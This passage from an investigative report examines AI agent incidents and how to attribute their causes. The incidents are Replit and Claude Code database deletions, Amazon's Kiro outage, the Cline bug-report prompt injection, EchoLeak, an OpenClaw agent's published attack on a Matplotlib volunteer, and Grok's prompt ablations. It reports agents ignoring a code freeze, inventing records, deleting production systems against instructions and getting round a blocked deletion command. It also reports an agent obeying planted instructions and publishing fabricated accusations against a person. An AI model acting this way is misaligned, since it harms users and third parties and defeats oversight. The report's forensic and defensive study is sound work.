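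The Register's account also weakens the theory that the agent invented records to hide the deletion. Lemkin was already complaining that the agent covered up bugs with fake data before the deletion became known, and The Register lists the 4,000 fictional people among the agent's "other errors". The fake records may have been a separate problem that started earlier.

The evidence doesn't show why the agent kept changing things during a code freeze, when Lemkin had forbidden changes. He had repeated the ban eleven times in capital letters, so a vague instruction is an unlikely explanation. But the project had run for more than 100 hours, and an investigator would need to check whether the warnings were still in the text the model received when it issued the command. Replit's remedies didn't depend on the answer. It gave each app separate databases for development and live use (Lemkin's had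 used one for both), gave the agent the missing documentation, and added a mode for planning without making changes. SaaStr doubted that any of this would enforce a freeze.

### Grigorev takes the blame

Alexey Grigorev, founder of the teaching community DataTalks.Club, blamed neither the agent nor the hosting company. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, destroyed the community's course site on the night of 26 February 2026. The site held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores.

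The deletion involved Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud servers and databases. Terraform keeps a list of what it manages in a "state file", and its destroy command removes everything on the list. Grigorev was adding a new website to the Terraform project that already ran the course site. Claude advised keeping the two separate, but Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

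Grigorev had also changed laptops and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform found an empty list and began to build everything again. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalls that the plan listed about a hundred new items when there should have been five or six. Claude was already creating them because Grigorev had turned off its requests for permission. Grigorev stopped it and told it to delete only the duplicates, leave production alone and show the list before deleting anything.

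While Claude worked, Grigorev copied over an archive containing the old state file and pointed the agent to it for comparison. Claude unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev did not notice. Claude then proposed the destroy command, saying it would be simpler than removing items one at a time, and Grigorev thought this made sense. Because the state file now described the real course site, the command removed the site's database, network and servers.

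Fortune (2026) gave the root cause as "a small setup mistake on a new laptop" that had confused the automation about what was real. This is only partly right. The missing file explains why Terraform built duplicates, but not why it deleted the course site. If the old file had stayed on the old laptop, the same destroy command would have removed only the duplicates. The command became dangerous because the agent put the old file, which was the correct one, in place without making clear what had changed.

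In the postmortem, Grigorev writes, "This incident was my fault." In the interview, Grigorev says that Claude is not to blame, but adds that someone doing the job by hand would not have unpacked the live state file into the working folder and then run destroy. If that is right, the incident would not have happened without the agent's error either. Grigorev can reasonably accept responsibility for delegating the work, but an investigator should still list what the agent got wrong. It had explicit instructions to leave production alone, and it had unpacked the file itself. In the message Grigorev quotes, the agent gives tidiness as the reason for the command and doesn't mention the file, which fits a mistake better than a deliberate breach.

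The case also shows a limit of human approval. Grigorev saw the proposal to run destroy and let it go ahead without knowing that the list had changed. An approval prompt might have helped if it had shown the items about to be deleted, but the command alone would have added little.

The automatic backups disappeared along with the database, as PocketOS's backups had seemed to. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the site, found a hidden copy and restored it after 24 hours. Grigorev then stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, turned on deletion protection and set up independent backups with a nightly test. In the interview, Grigorev argues that blocking particular commands gives weaker protection than cutting off access. Grigorev also retells a story from social media about an agent that was blocked from using one deletion command and wrote a short program that did the same thing.

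A later deletion seems to have had a more ordinary cause. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a variable collision, a programming error in which two parts of a program use the same name for different things. According to the headline, a safety feature had automatically switched the work to a different model, Opus 4.8, and the switch may have contributed. As with Alibaba's unnamed agent, an investigator has to establish which model was acting when the error occurred.

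### Amazon and the Kiro outage

Amazon and its employees gave conflicting accounts of a service interruption. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that part of AWS had been interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025, after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending.

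Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error". In a public statement, it blamed the interruption on a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. Amazon called the event extremely limited, said it had received no customer inquiries about it, and announced new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

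The employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's agents received the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that they normally would. Both sides agree that the access controls were too weak, but they disagree about whether the agent's choice to delete the environment also counts as a cause.

Amazon's comparison with other tools works for the permissions but not for the choice to delete the environment. An ordinary script with too much access deletes what its author wrote it to delete. If the engineer asked Kiro to rebuild the environment, Kiro was acting much like a script, and "user error" is a fair description. If the engineer asked it to repair a fault and it chose by itself to delete the environment, its judgment was a root cause alongside the role's permissions. The engineer's request would largely settle this,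 but Amazon has not made it public. Amazon's internal postmortem presumably quotes or summarises it.

Amazon's explanation has another gap. The company told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Broader permissions allow more commands to succeed, but they should not stop Kiro from asking the engineer to approve them. Either the engineer approved the deletion, someone had turned the requests off, or the requests failed. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests the requests were off, though the remark covered two outages and not this one specifically.

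The second outage is disputed. Employees described an earlier disruption involving another Amazon assistant, Q Developer. In its published statement, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", yet the Financial Times quotes the company as saying that the cause was user error "in both instances". Both statements can be true if something did go wrong but, as Amazon also told the newspaper, it did not affect an AWS service that customers use. Amazon added that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To test that, it would have to compare failure rates for similar changes made with and without agents, and it published no such figures.

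Corey Quinn, a consultant who helps companies reduce their AWS bills, takes the opposite view. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) accuses Amazon of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect an AI product. As the main evidence, Quinn writes that AWS usually explains its outages briefly and well, but published two rebuttals within three weeks when newspapers mentioned AI. This is decent evidence that the subject was sensitive for Amazon, but we can learn little from it about what Kiro did in December.

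The second rebuttal concerned Amazon's shopping site, which had several outages in one week in March 2026. Amazon acknowledged that one of them, the case of the outdated wiki, involved an AI tool, but maintained that the cause was "unrelated to AI". That is hard to accept, since the engineer was following the tool's inaccurate advice. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the phrase before the meeting. Whoever removed it may have been correcting an unsupported claim or trying to avoid embarrassment. Readers could tell which if the postmortem explained why a suspected cause was dropped.

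### Who gains from each verdict

Amazon sells agents as well as using them, so, as GeekWire notes, a story about outages caused by AI is particularly unwelcome there. Attributing an outage to "user error" protects the product and puts the blame on an engineer whom the public can't identify or question. The employees who spoke to the Financial Times also had an interest in how the outage was explained. Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and blaming Kiro for an outage strengthened the case of those staff who doubted the tools were reliable enough.

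At PocketOS, Crane had angry customers and had contacted lawyers, so had reason to emphasise the suppliers' failures over the token in the company's own files. Railway benefited from calling the agent "rogue", and its explanation of the incident also advertised its newer tools for agents. Anthropic and Cursor would benefit if everyone blamed the token, because the deletion would then be seen as an access control problem.

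These interests make self-damaging admissions more valuable as evidence, but they don't show that anyone's account is false. Railway's admission that its setup process steered customers towards overly powerful tokens is better evidence than its description of the agent. Grigorev teaches Terraform and found the accident embarrassing, so the admission about ignoring Claude's advice is easy to believe. Grigorev's view that Claude wasn't to blame deserves less weight, because Grigorev wanted to keep using the tool and because the view is mainly a judgment about responsibility.

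## Cline: an automated assistant hijacked through a bug report

No outsider appears to have steered the agents at PocketOS, DataTalks.Club or Amazon, but someone tried to steer an AI assistant at Cline. Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent of the same name, used the assistant to sort bug reports filed on GitHub, where it hosts its code. On 28 January 2026 a stranger filed a report whose title contained instructions for the assistant. On 17 February someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline. The first event probably led to the second, but the public evidence doesn't fully connect them.

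### The assistant and the unauthorised release

Cline introduced the assistant on 21 December 2025. Each new bug report started a run of Anthropic's Claude. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), any GitHub user could open a report, and the assistant could run shell commands. An injected instruction usually reaches an agent through something it looks up, such as a web page. Here the software inserted the report's title directly into the assistant's prompt, so a stranger's text was mixed with the owner's instructions before the model took its first step.

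The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the weakness in late December. In *Clinejection*, Khan describes reporting it privately on 1 January and trying again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, without getting a useful reply. Khan published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the assistant within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

Two days later Cline told Khan that it had revoked every publishing token, but it had deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which programmers install packages, and the exposed one still worked. The unauthorised release was published at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, according to Cline's security notice in GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). The only change was an added line that installed OpenClaw, the agent that had bulk-deleted a Meta researcher's email. Cline published a clean version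 at 11:23 a.m. and marked the bad one as deprecated seven minutes later. The versions of Cline that run inside code editors were unaffected.

StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, because someone had published it by hand from a user account, while earlier releases had come from an automated process. In *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, StepSecurity's Likhith (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. That figure is plausible, because a report in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* puts the package's usual downloads at about 90,000 a week, or roughly 4,300 in eight hours. The number of affected machines may be lower, since automated build systems can download the same package many times.

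People also disagree about how much harm the release did. Cline's notice rates the severity low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. Likhith objects that OpenClaw keeps running in the background with wide access to the machine, which would make it useful to an attacker.

### Connecting the report to the release

To establish that a prompt injection occurred, an investigator has to find the outside text, show that the agent read it before its behaviour changed, match the harmful action to the instructions in the text, and rerun the job without that text. The text can be a message from another agent, as it was in the OpenAI case.

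The instruction that hijacked Cline's assistant was nearly lost. The person who filed the bug report closed it after five minutes and changed its title to "user error", and the report later disappeared from GitHub. Michael Bargury, who investigated the case with the help of an AI system, recovered the original title from GH Archive, an independent record of public activity on GitHub. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), the title mentioned a performance problem, followed by an instruction to install a helper program before continuing. Like Alibaba's firewall log, the archive was useful because the party under investigation could not edit it.

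The assistant almost certainly read the title, since every new report started a run with the title in the assistant's instructions. It is harder to tell whether the assistant obeyed, because GH Archive doesn't hold its transcripts. Cline's postmortem describes this route only in terms of what an attacker "could" do. The best public evidence comes from Khan, who tested similar titles on a copy of Cline's repository. Claude carried out the planted instruction in every test, so it probably did so on 28 January as well.

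A transcript could show whether the assistant's install command came from the bug report's title. The title pointed to one version of the helper program, identified by a long code. If the command contained the same code, the match could not be a coincidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey of how to trace agents' actions, recommends recording where each tool call's arguments came from.

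The assistant could not publish Cline by itself, but it shared a store of reusable files with the process that built Cline's nightly test releases, which held the publishing tokens. Someone running commands through the assistant could tamper with the shared files and steal the tokens when the nightly process used those files. Khan found signs of such tampering. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly builds failed in an unusual way that is typical of a tool Khan had published to demonstrate this attack. Khan called the assistant the most obvious way in but wrote that the route was unclear.

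| Step | Public evidence | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant obeyed the title | It ran on every report; Claude obeyed similar titles in Khan's copy | The assistant's transcript for 28 January |
| The intruder used the assistant to tamper with the nightly builds | Unusual build failures from 31 January | Records of which run wrote the shared files |
| The intruder took the npm token | An anonymous email on 10 February claiming to have working credentials; the use of the token a week later | Network records from the nightly builds |
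| The report's author published the release | The order of events | The registry's records of who used the token, and from where |

The last row is the weakest. Bargury attributes the whole sequence, from the report to the release, to one unknown GitHub user with "HIGH confidence". But in *Claude Code transcript* (2026), the published record of Bargury's work with the AI system, a draft from the previous day rates the claim that this user published the package as "LOW", for lack of direct evidence. Bargury's article cites no record that supplies this evidence. High confidence is justified for the claim that this user wrote the report, which the archive confirms. But the release came three weeks later, and a thief could have given or sold the token to someone else in that time. Khan was later more definite, and *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* quotes Khan as saying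 that "a different actor" attacked Cline directly and obtained the credentials, though the AI Incident Database still uses the word "reportedly".

The same transcript shows how easily an investigator can blame the wrong person. An earlier draft attributed the attacker's account to Khan with medium confidence, because the timing and technique were similar. It also listed an internet address from Khan's experiments among the signs of the attack, until Bargury questioned it. Khan denied owning the account and confirmed that the test repository had been public. The attacker's title used the same invented name for the helper program as Khan's tests. The shared name is good evidence of copying, but it doesn't identify the copier, because anyone could have read Khan's tests.

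### Rerunning the job without the text

Khan's tests showed that the planted text was enough to make Claude install the program. To show that it was also necessary, an investigator needs runs without it. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, built such comparisons for 96 reported incidents and ran five current models on them. Each reconstruction has a control that lacks only the suspected cause. For an injection, the control replaces the planted text with neutral text of the same length in the same place, so that the agent reads just as much. The effect of the text is then:

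P(harm given the planted text) − P(harm given the neutral text)

In the 43 reconstructions where the reported cause was an instruction from an untrusted source, DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in 28% of runs with the planted text and 1% of control runs without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in the runs with the planted text. An investigator who reran an incident on Sonnet 4.6 could therefore wrongly conclude that the text had been harmless. The rerun should use the model from the incident, which in Khan's test of Cline's setup was Claude Opus 4.5.

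A rerun can also fail because the copy leaves something out. Wang and colleagues had to restore a missing detail of the product before some attacks worked. In four cases, the product automatically loaded an image in the agent's reply, and loading it sent the data to the attacker. Too few reruns can also miss the harm. If 15 runs cause none, the true rate could still be as high as about 20%, or about 11% after 30 harmless runs.

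For Cline, a fair control would be a title of the same length that only described the performance problem. A second variant could mention that the helper program was missing without telling anyone to install it. If the assistant still installed the program, it was acting on information from strangers as well as their instructions, and training it to ignore planted instructions would not fix that.

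### Choices that gave the attack its effect

Even if every step in the attack were proven, "an attacker did it" would explain only where the instruction came from, not why a bug report could be used to reach the publishing tokens.

The assistant was dangerous because it could run commands on a machine that shared files with the release process. Its GitHub permissions let it read the code and edit bug reports but do little else, so a reviewer who looked only at those permissions would probably have approved it. Khan recommended limiting the assistant to reading files and running a few necessary GitHub commands, and keeping shared files out of any process that holds publishing credentials. Either change would probably have blocked this attack route.

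Khan also pointed out that the tokens for nightly releases had the same permissions as those for full releases. If Cline had published nightly releases under a separate identity, someone who stole the nightly tokens could have damaged only those releases.

Cline also had several chances to intervene. Khan's first report arrived 27 days before the attack. On 10 February Khan forwarded the anonymous claim that the credentials still worked. Cline answered that it had replaced them all and had checked every release up to 9 February without finding an unauthorised one. That check couldn't rule out that someone had stolen the npm token but not yet used it to publish anything. Cline had confirmed the replacement on an npm page that listed no active tokens, but later learned that this page did not show the exposed one. Trying the old token to see whether npm rejected it would have been a better test.

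If Cline had deleted the right token on 9 February, the release a week later would have failed, no matter how thoroughly someone had hijacked the assistant in January. Deleting the wrong token was therefore a root cause, along with the assistant's access to commands, the shared files and the attack. Khan's public test repository was at least a contributing factor if the attacker copied from it. The attacker might have found the weakness without it, since another security company had already described the same kind of misconfiguration.

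Claude's behaviour belongs on the list too, because it followed the planted text every time Khan tried it. It's hard to call this misalignment, since coding agents routinely install programs before starting work, and Khan notes that the installation ran the attacker's code before the model could inspect it.

### EchoLeak, an attack without a known victim

In 2025 researchers at Aim Security found a similar weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant mentioned earlier, and named it EchoLeak. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and send private information to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. The researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it on its servers before they published their findings in June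 and said no customers were affected.

The Aim researchers had written the email themselves, so they didn't have to search for the outside text or guess whether Copilot had followed it. It was still uncertain whether anyone else had used the flaw first. Cline's investigators, by contrast, knew what the harm was but were unsure how it had come about. Microsoft's statement is reassuring, but copying information leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed in a way that the deletion of a database can't.

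Most reported prompt injections are, like EchoLeak, demonstrations by researchers. Wang and colleagues sorted 199 agent incidents and found that 76 of the 89 attacks demonstrated by researchers were prompt injections. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in actual use, only 2 were prompt injections, and 62 had no attacker. The count of 2 is probably somewhat low, because quiet thefts are less likely to be reported than lost data. Even so, an investigator facing a deleted table should usually look for an ordinary cause first.

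### Finding the planted passage

Bargury needed to recover only a title. An agent that has spent hours reading web pages and email may have taken in hundreds of thousands of words, and the injected instruction could be anywhere in them. *LongPIBench* (2026), a set of tests for prompt injection in long documents, finds that even simple attacks often succeed when there is no defence, wherever in the document the attacker puts them. The agent's own judgment of whether it was attacked is unreliable, because a model can wrongly conclude that it is under attack.

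Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed *PromptLocate*, which they describe as the first method for finding the planted passage. It first splits the text wherever two neighbouring words differ sharply in meaning, then uses a detector to look for instructions. The detector asks a language model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, something in the text has probably diverted it.

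PromptLocate uses this detector to search for the shortest opening section of the text that sets it off. It flags the last piece of that section as suspect, sets it aside, and repeats the search until the rest of the text appears clean. Each check halves the remaining range, so each search of a 1,000-piece text takes about ten checks.

The detector tends to miss false information that accompanies a planted instruction, since the information doesn't tell the model to do anything. PromptLocate therefore also measures whether a suspect passage fits its surroundings:

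score = log P(later text given the clean text before it) − log P(later text given the clean text plus the suspect passage)

A positive score means that the passage makes the later text less likely, which suggests that it doesn't belong there.

Jia and colleagues report that PromptLocate was accurate against eight existing attacks and eight more that they designed to evade particular steps of the method. The second set is a demanding test because it assumes an attacker who knows how PromptLocate works. But they tested it on single documents and tool results already known to be contaminated. An investigator with a full transcript must first work out whether there was an attack at all, and which documents and tool results to examine.

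Newer methods analyze whole runs. *AgentTracer* (2026) starts from a suspicious action and traces it back to the point where the injection entered. It found the correct point in 94% of 100 recorded attacks, against about 70% for general-purpose agents on the same task. The attacks averaged only four tool calls, so a run lasting hours could be much harder. *DriftNet* (2026) identified the exact entry points in 98.7% of 775 attacked runs. When it failed, it usually got the whole run wrong, so an investigator could not expect to find the right passage near its answer. Its test runs were a held-out part of its own dataset, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would perform against attackers who write differently or adapt to it.

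These figures describe performance when an attack has taken place. Suppose a tool finds 94% of real injections but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the incidents without one. If 2 in 72 incidents are injections, as in the catalogue compiled by Wang and colleagues, about 35% of the tool's alarms will be real, and the rest will flag text that was not an injection. The 5% is an assumption, but the example shows why investigators should check a tool's finding with a rerun before reaching a verdict.

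An instruction can also be present without having caused anything. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) tries to find the passage that guided a particular action by using the model's attention, a measure of how strongly it draws on each part of its input as it writes. This is closer to what the investigator wants to know, but it requires access to the model's internal activity, which users of commercial models usually lack.

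For someone repairing the software, how the malicious text got in may matter more than the text itself. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) therefore looks for the function call in the program's source code that first admitted the malicious content. At Cline, the equivalent was the line that pasted each report's title into the assistant's instructions. Deleting the stranger's report would have left that line in place, and another malicious title could have reached the assistant the same way.

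## An agent's attack on a software volunteer: the instructions its operator wrote

A stranger wrote the text that hijacked Cline's assistant, but an agent also reads text from its operator, the person who sets it up and runs it. That text can contribute to harm even if it contains no harmful instructions. In February 2026 an agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. The operator later released the file that set the agent's personality. It contained no instruction to attack anyone, but Shambaugh thought it explained much of why the agent published the article.

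### The rejected contribution

The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, the software also involved in the bulk deletion of a Meta researcher's email. It submitted a small change to Matplotlib that was meant to make some code run faster. According to Willison (2026), the change responded to a request labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh had written that request to give beginners an easy start. Matplotlib's rules require that any new code involve a person who understands it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes closing the contribution as routine.

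On 11 February the agent answered with a link to an article of about 1,100 words on its own website. It had looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and used them to accuse him of hypocrisy. It also made up some facts. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent. The agent later published an apology but left the article up.

### Agent, operator or impostor

At first, outsiders could not tell who was responsible. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* pointed out that MJ Rathbun might be an agent acting by itself or a human pretending to be one. Rathbun could also have been an agent whose operator had told it to retaliate.

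The best early evidence was the account's public activity on GitHub. Using a method from a reader, Robert Lehmann, Shambaugh found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The article appeared eight hours into that stretch. Shambaugh also analysed the activity by time of day, but much of it was in response to other people, so the results seemed to reflect American users' habits more than the agent's.

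A person typing by hand could hardly have kept that up, and the long posts followed each other too quickly for anyone to have researched and written them unaided. This makes a human impostor unlikely. The pace is much weaker evidence about whether the operator asked for the article, because a one-line request takes a few seconds and would leave no trace on GitHub. The posts also read like AI writing, unlike the operator's later statement, which has spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. But an agent would write in the same style whether or not someone had told it what to write about.

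After the operator came forward, Shambaugh gave odds for each explanation.

| Explanation | Main evidence for it | Main weakness | Shambaugh's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted unprompted | The operator denied directing it; the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit trolling | The denial is anonymous, and nobody has published the private logs | 75% |
| The operator directed or approved the article | The operator could send messages throughout, and waited six days to come forward | No message asking for an attack has surfaced | 20% |
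| A person posed as an agent | Nobody had seen an attack like it before; a study estimated that humans produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents | The speed and the 59 hours of activity | 5% |

Shambaugh also considered money as a motive, because someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story began to spread. The cryptocurrency seemed more likely to be the work of opportunists with no link to the operator.

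### What the operator's statement added

The operator, who is still anonymous, called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to find bugs, fix them, schedule its own work and blog frequently about what it was doing. When it reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

The operator denied requesting the attack and said they had not read the article before it appeared. Between those two denials, the published statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". A missing "not" is by far the most likely explanation, since the sentence makes little sense otherwise. But the wording bears on whether the operator directed the attack, so an investigator would want to see the operator's messages to the agent.

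The operator's account of what happened next also differs slightly from the agent's. The operator recalled sending only "you should act more professional" after the agent reported negative feedback. In a comment posted before the operator came forward, the agent mentioned guidance to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing". In both accounts, the correction came after the article. Either the operator sent more than they remembered or the agent misreported what it was told. Shambaugh advised against relying on the comment, in which the agent also seemed to claim that it had deployed itself.

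A 75% probability of an unprompted attack therefore seems reasonable, but it depends heavily on the word of someone with good reason to deny involvement. The first two explanations are also hard to separate. A reader who commented on Shambaugh's second post suspected that the operator had asked for something milder, such as an emotional response arguing against discrimination. If so, the operator did ask for an article, though perhaps not the one that appeared.

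The operator's computer probably held the evidence of what caused the attack. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) presents a tool that builds a timeline of an OpenClaw agent's activity from its logs, session transcripts and configuration changes. But the operator deleted the agent's machines, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable", according to a notice quoted in Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* The operator had also switched between models from several companies, and nobody has established which model wrote the article.

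Some later research treats these questions as closed. *No One to Blame* (2026) refers to the agent's "autonomous attack" without Shambaugh's one-in-four doubt.

Shambaugh argued that the exact scenario hardly matters, because easy and effective harassment is dangerous whoever starts it. That is a fair warning to the public, but the remedy depends on who started the attack. If the operator ordered it, the main problem is a person misusing a tool. If the agent acted unprompted, well-meaning operators need protection too, such as a rule that a person must approve any article about a named individual.

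### Was the file an error, an instruction or a nudge?

OpenClaw agents read a file called SOUL.md at the start of each session. The standard version begins by telling the agent it is "becoming someone". MJ Rathbun's version began "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" It told the agent to have strong opinions, call things out, champion free speech and not stand down when it was right. It also contained what it called the only real rule, which began "Don't be an asshole".

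Before the file was released, Shambaugh had thought it entirely possible that someone had written an order to retaliate into it. The released file made that less likely. The agent had posted a nearly identical copy on its blog, which Shambaugh took as evidence that the file was genuine, but this evidence is weak because the operator could also post there. Even a genuine file might differ from the one the agent was using on 11 February, because OpenClaw agents can edit their own instructions.

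The operator's file was probably a nudge, meaning that it made a hostile reply more likely without asking for one. An instruction names something the agent should do, and the file didn't tell the agent to attack Shambaugh. Its one firm rule discouraged an attack. The file would be a configuration error if it differed from what the operator intended, or if the operator should have known it was unsuitable. The operator hasn't claimed that it differed from what they intended.

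However, the operator had instructed the agent to blog. An article about a rejected contribution was the kind of post the operator had requested, so the personality file may have influenced only its tone. The operator was also the person most likely to stop the article, but had given up that role by habitually answering "dont ask me". An investigator who studied only the personality file would miss both the instruction to blog and the operator's replies.

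Shambaugh called the agent's behaviour misaligned, but it was misaligned only if the agent recognised that its operator didn't want the attack. The file encouraged the agent both to push back and to behave decently, and nobody has published the agent's reasoning. It may have misjudged how far it could push back while still behaving decently.

To measure the file's influence, an investigator could stage the rejection many times on a copy of the project, half with MJ Rathbun's file and half with the standard one, keeping the model, the blogging instruction and everything else the same. Suppose the agent writes a personal attack in 5 of 100 runs with MJ Rathbun's file and in 1 of 100 with the standard one. The file would be only a nudge, because 95 of 100 runs with it are harmless. It could still be a root cause, because at most about one of the five attacks would have happened anyway, so there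 is at least an 80% chance that the standard file would have prevented any particular attack.

If the rates were equal, the investigator would look instead at the model, the blogging instruction or the rejection itself. A third set of runs with no personality file would also help. Shambaugh had suggested that lines in the standard file, such as the instructions to have opinions and be resourceful, could have been enough to produce the article.

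Researchers have begun to run similar comparisons. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes separate experiments with thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook that changed only SOUL.md, only the model, or only the file of operating rules. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), researchers reran five Claude Code agents for 30 hours in a virtual world without their SOUL.md and with a shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities the agents took up. This is weak evidence against the idea that personality files control what agents do, but an agent can take up the same activities and behave much more rudely while doing them.

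404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes another agent that behaved similarly, writing several angry blog posts after Wikipedia's editors blocked it. If its operator gave it milder instructions than MJ Rathbun had, that would suggest MJ Rathbun's file mattered less than it seems to, but an investigator would first need to read those instructions.

It is also unclear who wrote the file. The operator didn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared or changed, and said the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, where it could have picked up ideas from other agents' posts. Several lines look like AI writing, but the free speech line misspells "amendment", a mistake a person is much more likely to make than a language model. Shambaugh thought the operator had probably written some lines and the agent had added others. *Behavioral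 Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* cites the case as documented "personality drift", which is a stronger claim than Shambaugh made. Its researchers did not let their own agents edit SOUL.md, a sensible precaution whichever account is right.

### How xAI tested Grok's prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was in a much better position to test its instructions when its chatbot Grok began posting antisemitic messages on X in July 2025, because it still had the whole system. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Suspicion first fell on a recent line in Grok's public system prompt, which told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on 8 July, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported.

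xAI then gave a different explanation. In a statement quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company blamed an update, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, that had accidentally added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. They stayed active for 16 hours. The full statement, which *groks instructies* reposts, lists eleven lines. xAI held three of them responsible. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply just like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

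xAI said its engineers had found these lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation, as leerob, in *Ablations*, explains, removes one piece at a time and measures what happens. For a prompt, the engineers would replay the posts that triggered the offensive replies, first with every line in place and then with one line missing. The effect of that line is the difference between the two rates of offensive replies, as in the reruns with and without planted text. The engineers would then put the line back, remove the next one and repeat. xAI published no rates, and it didn't specify whether its engineers removed lines singly or in groups.

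Removing one line at a time can give misleading results when lines act together. Suppose a prompt contains lines A and B, and Grok replies offensively to 20% of test posts when both are present. Either line alone might be enough to cause these replies, or both might be needed.

| Lines in the prompt | Offensive replies if either line is enough | Offensive replies if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
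| A and B | 20% | 20% |
| A only | 20% | 0% |
| B only | 20% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% |

If either line alone is enough to cause the harm, removing only A or only B changes nothing. The engineers would conclude that neither line matters, although together they cause all the harm. If both lines are needed, removing either one stops the harm, so each seems to account for the full 20 percentage points. An engineer who tested only A would blame it alone, although B was needed too.

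Grok's prompt seems to have had overlaps of this kind. The line about offending people who are politically correct closely resembles the public line that xAI deleted on 8 July. If both were active, each could have hidden the other's effect. xAI's statement doesn't mention the public line, so readers can't tell whether the engineers tested it. Two of the three lines xAI blamed also overlap, because both encouraged Grok to match the people it was talking to.

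Engineers can catch many of these cases by also starting with none of the suspect lines and adding them one at a time. In the example, adding line A alone produces offensive replies if either line is enough, and none if both are needed. Engineers can also remove lines in pairs, as KodeKloud's course notes recommend for parts that are likely to interact. With eleven lines, testing all 55 pairs is manageable, but there are 2,048 combinations, so engineers usually need a better experimental design than trying them all.

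The choice of test posts can also hide an effect. According to xAI, the line about tone led Grok to continue in the spirit of earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. A test that used only polite threads would probably have missed this effect. xAI checked its repair by replaying the threads that had triggered the offensive replies. By then it had deleted all eleven lines, which was safer than deleting only the three it blamed. But it had also reworked the rest of the system, so a clean result couldn't show that those three lines had been the cause.

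xAI described the root cause as independent of the language model behind Grok. Before that explanation appeared, Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, had told Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was more likely than a system prompt to explain the posts. Messing compared relying on one prompt line to prevent Nazi rhetoric to attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. Both could be partly right. The added lines may have triggered the behaviour in a model whose training left it too easy to trigger. xAI could test this by giving the same eleven lines and the same threads to other models. If they stayed civil, Grok's training would be a root cause as well.

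In MJ Rathbun's file, "Have strong opinions", "Don't stand down" and "Call things out" all encourage confrontation, so removing only one of them might change little. An investigator should remove all three together before concluding that the file was harmless.

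## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face: why they broke in

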